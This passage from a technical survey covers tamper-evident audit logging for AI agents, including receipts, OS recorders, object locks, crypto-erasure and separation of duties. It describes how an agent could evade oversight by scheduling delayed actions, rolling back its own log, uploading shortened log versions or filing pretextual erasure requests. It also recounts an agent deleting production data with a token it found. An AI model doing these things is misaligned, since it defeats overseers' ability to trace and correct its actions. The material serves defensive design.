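*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway signs a receipt for each call and distinguishes four outcomes: the tool finished, the tool reported a failure, the tool's server rejected the request before running it, or the server crashed partway. It classified all 40 test calls correctly, ten of each kind. Telling a rejection from a crash matters for payments, because the agent can safely correct and resend a rejected request, but if the server crashed, the money may already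 have moved. The receipts cover every action only if the agent can't bypass the gateway, for example through a command line. A tool that falsely reports success also still gets a receipt for success.

A recorder in the operating system also captures what happens inside a command. The harness's log might show only that the agent ran a script, while the recorder shows which files the script deleted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines this record with the model's traffic, read before encryption and after decryption. Its recorder slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. It follows only the agent and the programs the agent starts, and it links an action to a model's reply partly by whether the two occur within half a second of each other.

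An agent can escape such a recorder by arranging for something to happen later. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a hijacked agent that adds a task to the system's scheduler, which opens a connection to the attacker an hour later. The agent didn't start the scheduler and may no longer be running, so AgentSight doesn't trace the connection back to it. An agent could schedule a database restore for midnight in the same way. AgentLoupe attaches a label to each file the agent writes and passes it on to any program that opens the file. In two demonstrations, it traced the later action to the conversation that caused it. It slowed tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often the labels spread to unrelated actions or miss ones the agent caused.

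Of the parties that could record an agent's action, the service that receives the request is the hardest for the operator to control. In Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026), each service that an agent calls signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's key, so they can't forge a receipt. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond. But actions that don't call a service, such as deleting a local file, produce no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can issue false ones. The owner also can't be sure of receiving every receipt. If the log returns only ten of twenty, those ten still have valid inclusion proofs, so the proofs don't reveal that any are missing.

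Figuera writes that no service has adopted the scheme and that none has much reason to. But companies already have something similar for payments, because the payer doesn't write the bank statement. For this agent, a gateway for tool calls and a daily copy of the bank statement would probably catch more than a more elaborate log inside the harness.

### Before and after each action

As Wu and colleagues' crash tests showed, a single entry per action can mislead whether the harness writes it before or after the action. Writing two entries avoids some of this ambiguity. The first states what the agent is about to do, and the second states what happened. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) presents this as a reusable pattern for agent software, with a separate kind of entry for errors. An auditor can read the combinations as follows:

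| Entry before | Entry after | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Success or failure | The recorder saw the action finish |
| Present | Missing | The action may or may not have happened |
| Missing | Present | Somebody removed an entry, or the recorder has a fault |
| Missing | Missing | Nothing happened, or the action bypassed the recorder |

If the second entry is missing, the harness has to check with the bank, so the first entry must include the payee, the amount and the payment reference. Zhao and colleagues found that an IETF draft on agent identity requires logs to include the action requested but doesn't require details such as the recipient. A log that met only that minimum could show that the agent had asked to make a payment without showing who was to be paid.

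The company also has to decide whether the agent should stop when the recorder can't write. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker, a program that checks a coding agent's requests and carries them out. The broker writes one log entry before an action and another afterward. It doesn't act if it can't write the first, and if it can't write the second, it reports the problem, but the action has already taken effect. The broker also checks the existing log when it starts and won't add to it if it's damaged.

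If an agent stops whenever it cannot write to its log, a full disk could interrupt its repair of a failed service and leave customers without that service. An attacker could also disable the agent by filling the disk. But if the agent continues without a log, the attacker can fill the disk and then have the agent act without a record. For payments, deletions and restores, stopping is the better choice, since a delay usually does less harm than a large action that nobody can trace. An agent that only reads public web pages could reasonably continue, holding its log entries in memory until the recorder recovers.

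When the harness fails to write the second entry, it shouldn't automatically undo the action, because the undo would be another action it can't log. It should stop taking new actions until it has found out what happened and recorded it.

Even the first entry can disappear if it was only in memory when the power failed. The broker can force each entry onto the disk before acting, but this is optional, and the measurements in *Names Are Not Objects* were taken with it off. A company that relies on the first entry as evidence should turn it on for important actions and accept the delay.

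### Comparing records when the agent can undo

Financial auditors routinely check records in both directions. They test whether recorded transactions occurred by tracing entries in the books to outside evidence, and test completeness by tracing outside evidence to the books. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) turns this into an exact test for agents. Write s₀ for the state before a run and s₁ for the state after it. The observed changes are

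D = delta(s₀, s₁)

The test compares D with the irreversible actions that the log lists as approved and successfully carried out. Each change must match one logged action with the same operation and target, and vice versa. The test exposes unapproved changes, logged actions that never happened, and actions that hit the wrong target.

An agent that can undo its actions can pass this test with an incomplete log, because D contains only the net change. In the payroll example, the agent removes the access it gave itself, so D is empty and the log passes even if it contains none of the agent's actions. An overseer of such an agent therefore has to compare the log with another record of events, not just with the state.

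That other record must include the undo commands themselves. Suppose the payments agent pays Marlow Packaging at 09:04 and restores the accounts and its own log to 09:03 at 09:06. It then continues working. At the end of the day, an auditor compares the log with records from the bank, the mail gateway and a gateway in front of the database:

| Action | Agent's log | Outside record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
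| 09:04, pay Marlow Packaging | Missing | The bank has the payment | Omission |
| 09:06, restore the accounts to 09:03 | Missing | The database gateway has the command | Omission, which explains the first |
| 09:10, email Marlow Packaging for a refund | Present | The mail gateway has no such email | Invention, or an email by another route |
| 09:15, pay Marlow Paper | Present | The bank has the same payee and amount | Match |

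Without the database gateway, the auditor would still find the missing payment but might blame a fault in the harness. The restore command shows the cause and which period to examine. The outside record should therefore include every rollback, including restoring a snapshot, rewinding a conversation or forcing a new history onto a Git server. It should also include the creation and deletion of checkpoints, because deleting one can remove the only copy of an earlier state. In *Parallax* (2026), the log includes every snapshot and every action the agent proposes, and the agent's process can't read, change or delete the log. *ACRFence* proposes a log of irreversible actions to prevent duplicates, which could also serve as an outside record if the restore doesn't affect it.

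Matching the entries is often the hard part, because the bank may post a payment the next day, and two payments can have the same payee and amount. A shared reference solves this, but many tools have no place for one. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), an account by practitioners in finance, reports that tools built without auditing in mind carried no case or session number, so the team had to change every tool's interface. Requiring a reference before anyone builds the tools is less work than adding one later.

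An overseer can also compare the log with what the agent tells its users. Maxwell's software checks whether each action the agent claims to have taken has a receipt, which would catch an agent that says it has restored a database when it hasn't. In 60 live runs, the software caught 25 of 26 unfounded replies but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. It raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking replies automatically, but it could help a person decide which runs to look at first.

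Two records can also agree when both are wrong. If the harness supplies the entries for both, the second is not an independent check on the first. If an action bypasses both recorders, comparing the records won't reveal it. A company can reduce the risk of such a bypass by giving the bank credentials only to the gateway, so that the agent has no other way to pay.

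## Write-once storage, retention and lawful deletion

If somebody deletes the only copy of a log, an anchor can show that the log existed, but it can't restore the entries. Write-once storage guards against this loss by preventing anyone from changing or deleting a record before a set date. But a company can't lock everything forever, because the law sometimes requires it to delete personal data, and logs can end up containing passwords and other secrets.

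### From optical disks to object locks

Early write-once storage relied on physical changes that could not be reversed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1997) described disks on which a laser burns a pattern into a metal film. A drive can read the pattern but cannot restore the film. The SEC's 1997 rule let stockbrokers keep records on such disks, or on any other medium that nobody could rewrite or erase. Brokers also had to number the disks, so that a missing one would leave a gap in the sequence, and keep duplicates in case a disk was lost.

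Cloud storage does the same job in software. Amazon's S3 service stores files, which it calls objects, in containers called buckets. As AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains (AWS is Amazon's cloud business), a bucket with this feature keeps every version of an object, and a lock protects one version until a chosen date. Suppose the harness saves the four-entry Marlow log under the name "payments-log" and locks it for a year. An agent that wants to get rid of it could try three things:

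- If it asks S3 to delete that version permanently, S3 returns an "access denied" error.
- If it sends an ordinary delete request, S3 reports success and adds a marker that makes the log look deleted. The locked version is still there underneath.
- If it uploads a two-entry log under the same name, S3 accepts it as a new version. Anyone who asks for "payments-log" will then get the short one.

The lock therefore preserves the true log but doesn't guarantee freshness. An auditor has to list all the versions or compare the newest one with an anchor.

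S3 has two kinds of dated lock, and a legal hold that has no end date:

| | Governance mode | Compliance mode | Legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the protection early | Anyone with the bypass permission | Nobody, including the account's root user | Anyone with permission to set legal holds |
| When it ends | On the set date | On the set date | When somebody removes it |

Governance mode protects a log from most users, but not from those with permission to bypass it. A bypass request must also include a special header, but Amazon's web console adds it by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked log there as easily as any other file. Other providers use the same names with different defaults. In Storj's *Object Lock*, the account owner and every user with default access to a project can override governance mode, so an agent using an ordinary employee's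 credentials could probably delete the log.

Compliance mode suits an agent's log better because nobody, even with stolen administrator credentials, can shorten the lock or switch it to governance mode. But a company that accidentally locks a huge video file for ten years has to keep it that long, so AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

### What a lock leaves exposed

A lock protects records only until it expires. Kerviel began hiding bets at Société Générale in 2005, and the bank found out in January 2008. With a one-year lock, anybody with permission to delete files could have removed the earliest records before the investigation began. S3 can also postpone the expiry date with an event hold. If the hold has a one-year duration, the lock stays at least a year from expiring until somebody releases the hold, and then the countdown starts. If an investigator releases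 it on 1 January 2027, the records stay locked until 1 January 2028.

A company can give a bucket a default lock of one year, but the uploader can override it by choosing a different period for an object. An agent that controlled the harness could therefore upload its log with a lock of one day. To prevent this, the company has to set a minimum period in the bucket's policy and make sure the agent can't edit that policy.

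Even in compliance mode, somebody can delete a locked log by deleting the AWS account that holds it. The company would almost certainly notice if the account also ran its website, but it would still lose the evidence. It should keep its logs in a separate account, and keep that account's credentials off any machine the agent can search.

Encryption adds another way to lose the log. If the company encrypts the log before uploading it and somebody destroys the key, nobody can read the file, even though the lock still protects it.

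A storage lock preserves false entries as well as true ones. The SEC worried about this when brokers first asked to store scanned paper on optical disks, because forgery is harder to detect in an image of handwriting than on the original page. In 1993 its staff excluded handwritten order tickets. The 1997 rule dropped that exclusion, partly because microfilm, which has the same weakness, had caused few problems since 1970. Likewise, locking a false entry from the harness only makes it permanent. If the harness uploads its log once an hour, entries can also be exposed to tampering for up to an hour before they are locked.

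### Storage that keeps every version

An object lock protects only the data someone chose to lock. *Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) instead proposes a disk or file server that keeps everything for a guaranteed period, such as a month, regardless of commands from the attached computer, even if an intruder controls that computer completely.

Each write creates a new version, and deleting a file only moves it into a history pool. The device also logs every request, including reads, with the user and machine that sent it. Only the device can write to this log. Suppose an agent takes over the harness's machine and cuts the Marlow log from four entries to two at 09:06. The device keeps the four-entry version and records the change. An administrator can later ask for the file as it was at 09:05. Hourly snapshots at 09:00 and 10:00 would not have included the four-entry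 version.

Restoring a file copies the old version forward as a new one, so a rollback adds to the history. An agent could therefore undo its own work on such a device without removing the evidence of it, at least for the guaranteed period. The device protects only data that reaches it, and a file that a program creates and deletes within seconds may never leave the computer's memory. The device's log may also name the wrong user if the network protocol doesn't verify who is making a request. The prototype used a version of NFS, a common file-sharing protocol, that didn't verify this.

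The prototype was about as fast as ordinary file servers of its day, and its audit log slowed two realistic workloads by 1% to 3%. Clearing out expired versions had a larger effect, cutting speed by about half in the worst case.

### How much space 30 days takes

If a system writes W bytes a day and keeps every version for D days, it needs

W × D

of history space. The first three rows below use daily volumes that Strunk and colleagues took from earlier studies. The last two assume an agent that takes 50 actions a minute, or 72,000 a day. One counts only its log, at 512 bytes an entry, and the other assumes that each action changes 100 kilobytes of files.

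| System | Written per day | Space for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| File system shared by a dozen researchers | 110 MB | 3.3 GB |
| Server in a large distributed file system | 143 MB | 4.3 GB |
| Server in a study of Windows NT computers | 1 GB | 30 GB |
| Agent's log only | 37 MB | 1.1 GB |
| Agent's changes to files | 7.2 GB | 216 GB |

The amount of data in the third row would have filled most of a 50-gigabyte disk in 2000, but today even the amount in the last row fits on a laptop. Storing only the differences between versions and compressing them can reduce the space further. Strunk and colleagues got a fivefold saving on a week of their own program code, but the saving would be far smaller for encrypted data, which hardly compresses.

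The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to fill the disk. An agent that wrote junk at 100 megabytes a second would fill 216 gigabytes in 36 minutes. The device could discard the oldest versions, which would let the agent destroy evidence by writing more junk. It could stop keeping new versions, leaving no history of the agent's next actions. Or it could refuse all further writes, which would stop everyone's work. Strunk and colleagues considered all three responses flawed. They suggested that the device detect unusual volumes early and slow down the machine responsible to give a person time to step in, but they hadn't tested how well this works. If the junk is in a compliance-mode bucket, the company has to pay to store it until the locks expire.

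The device also has commands that let administrators shorten the guaranteed period or erase every version between two times. Strunk and colleagues suggested protecting these commands with well-guarded keys or a physical switch on the device. A switch is a good defence against an agent because the agent would have to persuade a person to flip it.

### Which backups the PocketOS agent could reach

No lock protected the live PocketOS database that a coding agent deleted in April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before anyone had recovered the data. He wrote that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had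 created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete live data.

Railway, which hosted the database, doesn't dispute that the token worked. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did have narrower tokens. Abdelwahab also conceded that Railway's setup process didn't make clear which one to choose.

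Crane said the backups were on the deleted volume and were deleted with it, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer. Crane's reading was reasonable, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway's *Backups* still states this.

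So the agent could reach the backups that PocketOS could see, but not the ones that Railway kept for itself. Railway's own backups saved the data, but PocketOS couldn't rely on them in its planning. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that the company had its data back after two days. In the meantime, Crane helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, which the agent couldn't reach either.

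Railway's disaster backups don't cover every kind of deletion. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a database's contents with an SQL command asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The reply called the cases "two very different scenarios" because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for such cases. An agent with a database password could do as much damage as the PocketOS agent did without triggering this safeguard.

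Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes. This would have helped PocketOS, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes, but it would help less with an audit log that nobody reads at the weekend. If an agent deleted the log at six on a Friday evening, the deletion would become permanent at six on Sunday, while a locked copy in another company's storage would still be available on Monday.

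### What record-keeping rules require

From 1997, SEC Rule 17a-4(f) required brokers to keep any electronic records in write-once form. Brokers complained that this was expensive and did little good. Their everyday systems changed constantly, so they copied records into a second system just to satisfy the rule. Even SEC examiners usually asked for records from the everyday systems, which were easier to search.

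The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) added an alternative to write-once storage. A broker may now keep records in an ordinary system if the system's audit trail lets the broker recreate any original that somebody changes or deletes. The SEC argued that this gives the same protection as write-once storage, because examiners can test whether the system produces the original. It rejected a looser proposal to require only "appropriate systems and controls".

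An audit trail may not protect records as well as write-once storage does. The SEC acknowledged that its staff asked for the write-once copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record. A broker that chooses the audit trail may have no such copy, and the trail may be in the same system as the suspect record. A successful test under normal conditions doesn't show what would happen to the trail if an administrator restored the whole system from a backup.

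The rule covers automated changes as well as human ones, so an agent's changes must appear in the audit trail. According to the SEC's guide for small firms, *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the trail must include every change and deletion, its date and time, and, "if applicable", the identity of the individual responsible. The trail might therefore not show who gave the agent its instructions. The requirement applies only to final records, so if an agent changes a draft and then changes it back, the trail doesn't have to include either step.

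The 2022 amendments also let one of a broker's own executives promise to help regulators obtain its electronic records. Previously, the broker had to give an outside party access to the records, and that party made the promise. Using an executive is cheaper, but it removes an outsider who could have helped regulators if the broker itself was under suspicion.

Other regulators ask for different things:

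| Rule | What it requires | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4(f), for US brokers | Write-once storage, or an audit trail that can recreate the original | The retention period of the record |
| 21 CFR Part 11, for electronic records that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires | A time-stamped audit trail, in which changes must not obscure earlier entries | As long as the record itself |
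| India's company accounting rules | Accounting software with an edit log of every change, which nobody can disable | As long as the accounts |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, which providers and deployers must keep if they control them | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

The FDA's wording is closest to the bookkeepers' method because it requires corrections to leave the earlier value readable. A drug company's agent could add a reversing entry but couldn't overwrite the current records with an old copy unless the audit trail survived elsewhere. India's rule, in force since April 2023, addresses the simpler trick of switching off the log, making a change and switching it on again. Auditors there must report whether the log ran all year and whether anyone tampered with it.

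The AI Act is the only one of the four written for AI, and it is the least specific about protecting the log. None of the three articles requires write-once storage or tamper-evidence. Logs kept for only six months would also have missed Kerviel's early trades. According to Zhao and colleagues, the duty to log applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays a company's suppliers would probably fall outside both groups.

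### Deleting data by destroying its key

EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The right doesn't apply, for example, when another law requires a company to keep the data or the company needs it for a legal claim. Suppose entry 3 of the Marlow log includes the mobile number of a salesperson at Marlow Packaging, and the company has locked the log in compliance mode for seven years. After a year the salesperson changes jobs and asks the company to erase the number. The company no longer needs it, but S3 won't delete the entry, and changing it would break the hash chain.

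The company can avoid this conflict if it encrypts the number before it writes the entry. It uses a separate key K for each person and stores only the encrypted text:

c = Enc(K, number)

The hash chain covers the ciphertext c, not the number. When the salesperson asks for erasure, the company destroys the key K. The entry keeps the same bytes, so the lock and the chain are unaffected, but nobody can read the number again. This also works on copies that the company can't reach, such as old backups and the auditor's archive. At 32 bytes each, the keys for a million people would take up only 32 megabytes.

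But a rollback can undo the erasure. If an administrator restores the key store from last week's backup, K comes back, and the number becomes readable again in every copy. The company needs a list of destroyed keys that a restore doesn't affect, and has to destroy those keys again after each restore. It could keep the list in the audit log, which has to survive restores anyway.

Anyone who can destroy keys can also destroy evidence. If one key protected all of entry 3, destroying it to erase the phone number would also erase the payee and the amount. Each entry should keep such facts separate from personal details, and the agent shouldn't have access to the key store.

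### The audit log in aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that combines erasure with a hash chain. The gateway runs on a machine the agent has no credentials for. It checks a cryptographic tag on each message to confirm which user sent it, compares the agent's tool calls with a list of what that user may do, and logs every decision.

In tests with 15 models and eight attacks, the models that faced all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made. Kodathala acknowledges that this was predictable, because the policy denied those tools to the attacker. In a separate live test, the calls it blocked included an attempt to delete the audit log. But in a banking test, the gateway allowed payments only to known payees, so it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one.

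The gateway encrypts messages and the details of tool calls. When a record passes its retention date, the gateway clears the encrypted fields, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction as a new entry in the chain. It never deletes the row. The chain still verifies because it covers a hash of the content and the gateway's decision, but not the encrypted text. An overseer can still prove that the gateway allowed a certain call at a certain time, much as REBOUND's withdrawal marks prove that a deleted version once existed.

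Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying a key, but the paper describes clearing the encrypted data. The difference matters if the company has backups, because an old copy of the database still contains the encrypted fields and the gateway's master key can still decrypt them. Destroying the master key would solve that problem but make every other record unreadable too. A company with locked or offsite copies would need separate keys for each person or record.

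A hash chain alone doesn't reveal that an administrator has rewritten the whole log, so Kodathala recommends anchoring the log head externally, such as in a locked storage bucket. The gateway erases records by age, so anyone who could shorten the retention period could make it delete last week's payment records as routine maintenance.

### Redactable hashes

A company can also design the hash of an entry so that it can remove one field and keep the rest. It first hashes each field together with its own random number r:

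fⱼ = H(rⱼ, field j)

It then hashes the results to get the hash of the entry. For entry 3, with a time, a payee, an amount and a phone number, this gives

a₃ = H(f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄)

To erase the phone number, the company deletes the number and r₄ but keeps f₄. An auditor can compute f₁, f₂ and f₃ from the remaining fields, combine them with the stored f₄, and check that the result is still a₃. The company can't replace the phone number with a different one, because it would have to find another input that gives f₄. This method needs no keys, but the company has to delete the field from every copy, so it doesn't work for a copy that is already locked.

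Some designs use a chameleon hash, which has a secret key that lets its holder change the content without changing the hash. The holder can then correct an entry as well as erase part of it. But the log's integrity depends entirely on that holder, who could change "Marlow Packaging" to "Marlow Paper", and the hash chain and all its anchors would still match. A log meant to expose misconduct by an agent or its operator shouldn't use a chameleon hash unless an independent party holds the key and logs each use.

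### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

Erasing a phone number achieves little if someone can recover it from the hash. A computer that hashes a million numbers a second could try all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers in under three hours and see which one matches. The random number r₄ prevents this, as long as the company deletes it. Hashing the encrypted text c also works, since nobody can test a guess without the key.

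The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. It did not accept that hashing alone makes personal data anonymous, and it advised against putting personal data on a blockchain where this would conflict with data protection rules. The draft leaves room for designs in which the on-chain data reveals nothing once the company has deleted the original data and the secret random numbers or keys. A company that destroys those secrets is therefore in a much better position than one that keeps plain hashes.

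However well the company handles the hash, the rest of the entry can still identify a person. Suppose the company erases a customer's name, but the log shows that customer 48 asked for a refund at 10:02, and a separate list shows who customer 48 is. The entry is still personal data, so the company must either delete the list too or have a legal reason to keep both.

### Deletion requests as a pretext

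Someone who wants to hide evidence can use a lawful reason for deletion as a pretext. An agent that had paid the wrong supplier could claim that the log entry contained personal data and ask the company to erase it. An employee could send a false erasure request in a salesperson's name, or claim that a command in the log contained a password. The privacy team might approve any of these requests without knowing that the entry was evidence.

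Several precautions make this harder. The company can erase only the field the request concerns, so a request about a phone number never removes the payee. It can confirm the request with the person through contact details it had before the request. If an entry contains a leaked password, the company should change the password first, which removes most of the urgency. It can then redact the leaked password and keep the rest of the command.

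EU law normally allows a company a month to respond to an erasure request, so an agent seldom needs to erase anything within minutes. During that month, someone other than the agent can check whether the entry is part of a dispute or investigation and, if so, place a legal hold on it.

Each erasure should leave an entry that records the request, the fields removed and who approved it, but not the erased data. An overseer can then look for patterns, such as an agent whose requests often concern its own recent payments. The overseer can't tell whether a request was honest if the entry reads only "personal data removed". The company could let an independent reviewer see the field before it is erased and sign a short description of it, such as "mobile number of a supplier's employee".

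## Dividing the powers to act, undo, record and delete

A company can refuse a false erasure request only if whoever wants the entry gone can't erase it alone. Accountants have long applied this idea, called separation of duties, to money. They divide a sensitive process so that no single person can both commit a wrong and hide it.

### Four duties in an accounts department

The traditional division has four duties: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction, and reconciling the records with the asset. When a company pays a supplier, a manager approves the invoice, a cashier with access to the bank account sends the money, a bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger, and a fourth person compares the ledger with the bank statement.

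Fraud is easier when one person holds two financial duties. A cashier who also kept the ledger could pay a friend and record the payment as rent. A bookkeeper who also reconciled the accounts could enter a false figure and then confirm it. If different people have these duties, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. A separate person reconciling the accounts may also notice honest mistakes, such as an invoice from Marlow Paper that led to a payment to Marlow Packaging.

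The payments agent chooses the supplier, sends the money and marks the invoice as paid, duties that an accounts department would divide among different people. If the agent can also restore the database that holds the log, it can remove the evidence that someone checking its work would need.

Small teams often can't reserve each duty for one person, but they can let two clerks both request and approve payments, as long as neither approves their own requests. Security researchers call this dynamic separation of duty, and Nash and Poland describe an example from commercial practice.

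### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned these habits into rules for computers. Computer security at the time followed military needs, chiefly secrecy, but they argued that businesses worried more about fraud and error. Their paper led to a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

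In the Clark-Wilson model, people can change important data only through approved programs. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data:

(user, program, data)

For the payments agent, one item on the list could be (payments agent, "pay invoice", accounts). If the agent tried to change the accounts with a text editor, the system would find no matching item and refuse the change. Someone must check that the list as a whole separates the duties. Another program checks that the data make sense, for example that the ledger agrees with the bank balance.

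The model also requires an append-only log. Every approved program must write enough to it for a reader to reconstruct what the program did. No one who can approve a program or change its place on the list may run it.

Under these rules, an undo is another approved program, so it must add to the log and can't shorten it. But the rules apply only inside the system, so an administrator who restores the whole disk from outside bypasses them. The model also relies on whoever approves the programs, because a faulty "pay invoice" program could pay the wrong supplier without breaking any rule.

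A company can separate duties sensibly without following the Clark-Wilson model exactly. Nash and Poland found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions had a sound policy, including separation of duty, but didn't meet the model's rules.

### NIST's controls and the law

US federal agencies choose their security measures from a catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties to separate and to set people's access accordingly. NIST advises that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. Control AU-9 requires the organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these.

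The word "unauthorised" leaves a gap, because an agent that the company allows to restore the accounts database can erase a log stored there without doing anything unauthorised. NIST's enhancements to AU-9 help to close this gap:

- The organisation stores the log on a physically different system.
- Only some of the users with high-level access can manage logging, because people whom the log is meant to check could otherwise switch it off or edit it.
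- Two people must approve moving or deleting records. NIST suggests rotating this job to make collusion harder.

STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* shows that NIST's baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems include AC-5. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* shows that the same baselines limit who manages logging.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes internal controls a legal duty for listed companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must test them too. The Act doesn't list which duties to separate, but auditors look for separation of duties when they judge the controls. Section 802 makes it a crime to destroy or falsify records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. Prosecutors can charge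 only a person or a company, so a log that identifies the actor only as "payments agent" is of limited use to them.

Burke and colleagues, who designed the rollback monitor REBOUND, say that Sarbanes-Oxley depends on independent verification. They say their monitor is only the technical part of compliance, and that companies must still review people's access and separate their duties.

The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity suggests that drug manufacturers give the administrator role, including any right to alter files and settings, to people who aren't responsible for the content of the records. Otherwise a laboratory analyst whose sample failed a test could delete the result and test another sample. The guidance isn't binding, but it applies well to agents, so an agent that produces records shouldn't administer the system that stores them.

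### The Horizon accounts

Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office, shows how much harm can follow when one organisation can alter accounts, keep the audit data and investigate complaints. Fujitsu supplied and ran the system. Subpostmasters owned the branches and had to balance their accounts every four or five weeks, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's introduction in 1999 that it could show losses that weren't real. The inquiry found the same fault in the version introduced in 2010, and concluded that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about it. The Post Office nevertheless blamed subpostmasters for the losses. Courts convicted hundreds of them of offences such as theft and false accounting, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning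 most of the convictions.

The Post Office had also assured the public that nobody was altering branch accounts remotely. Subpostmasters sued, and the High Court found in Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) that Fujitsu staff could insert, change and delete transactions without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the version of Horizon used until 2010, they could insert a transaction through the branch's own counter, so that it looked like the subpostmaster's work. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep these powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have fully disclosed them even to the Post Office. They came to light largely because of evidence from Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer.

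Support staff could write entries that looked like a subpostmaster's, so a subpostmaster's name on an entry didn't prove who had made it. An agent that acts through a clerk's login creates the same doubt. The false shortfalls in the judgment came from software faults, and the case doesn't show that support staff stole money.

Fujitsu also kept the audit data, so the Post Office had to request extracts and might have to pay for them. The Post Office's other source of transaction data, Credence, had sometimes been wrong. Fraser called the audit data the best evidence and criticised the Post Office for failing to obtain it when suspending subpostmasters. "There is little point in having audit data if it is not consulted," the judge wrote. A reviewer therefore needs direct access to the log, without having to ask or pay the team under review.

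Complaints were handled no more independently. Fujitsu's staff sometimes ruled out user error as the cause of a fault and then closed the report with a misleading code. One subpostmaster, Mr Latif, whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and saw it disappear from the accounts. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the steps correctly, but the judge believed Mr Latif.

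The inquiry has left its evidence about who knew what for a later volume. Participants learned the rest of the report was unlikely to appear before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

### A permission table for the payments agent

The company with the payments agent could divide the work among five roles. The agent pays invoices. An undo service, which is an ordinary program, reverses changes to the accounts. A recorder outside the harness writes the log. A retention officer deletes old entries, and a reviewer checks the log against outside records.

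| | Act | Request undo | Execute undo | Append to log | Read log | Delete from log | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | Its own entries | No | No |
| Undo service | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recorder | No | No | No | Yes | Latest hash | No | No |
| Retention officer | No | No | No | No | Dates and legal holds | Expired entries | No |
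| Reviewer | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The agent can read its own log entries because, without them, a restored agent that has forgotten a payment may make it again. However, an agent that can read the log also learns what the reviewer will see. The reviewer can request an undo after finding a mistake, but a different reviewer should check that undo afterwards.

Nobody in the table can change permissions, so the company needs someone else who can. Under Clark and Wilson's last rule, that person should have none of the other rights.

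The mistaken payment to Marlow Packaging would go through the table like this:

| Time | What happens | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 09:04 | The agent pays Marlow Packaging | Act |
| 09:04 | The recorder logs the request and the bank's answer | Append |
| 09:40 | A clerk spots the mistake, and the agent requests an undo | Request undo |
| 09:50 | The finance manager approves it, because money has left the company | None (approval only) |
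| 09:51 | The undo service marks the invoice as unpaid and asks for a refund | Execute undo |
| 09:51 | The recorder logs both steps and the 12,000 dollars still missing | Append |
| 17:00 | The reviewer compares the log with the bank's statement | Read |
| Seven years later | The retention officer checks for legal holds and deletes the entries | Delete |

Suppose the agent tries to hide the payment instead. It can request that the undo service restore the accounts to 09:03, but the service doesn't have permission to change the log, so the record of the payment stays there and the recorder adds an entry for the restore.

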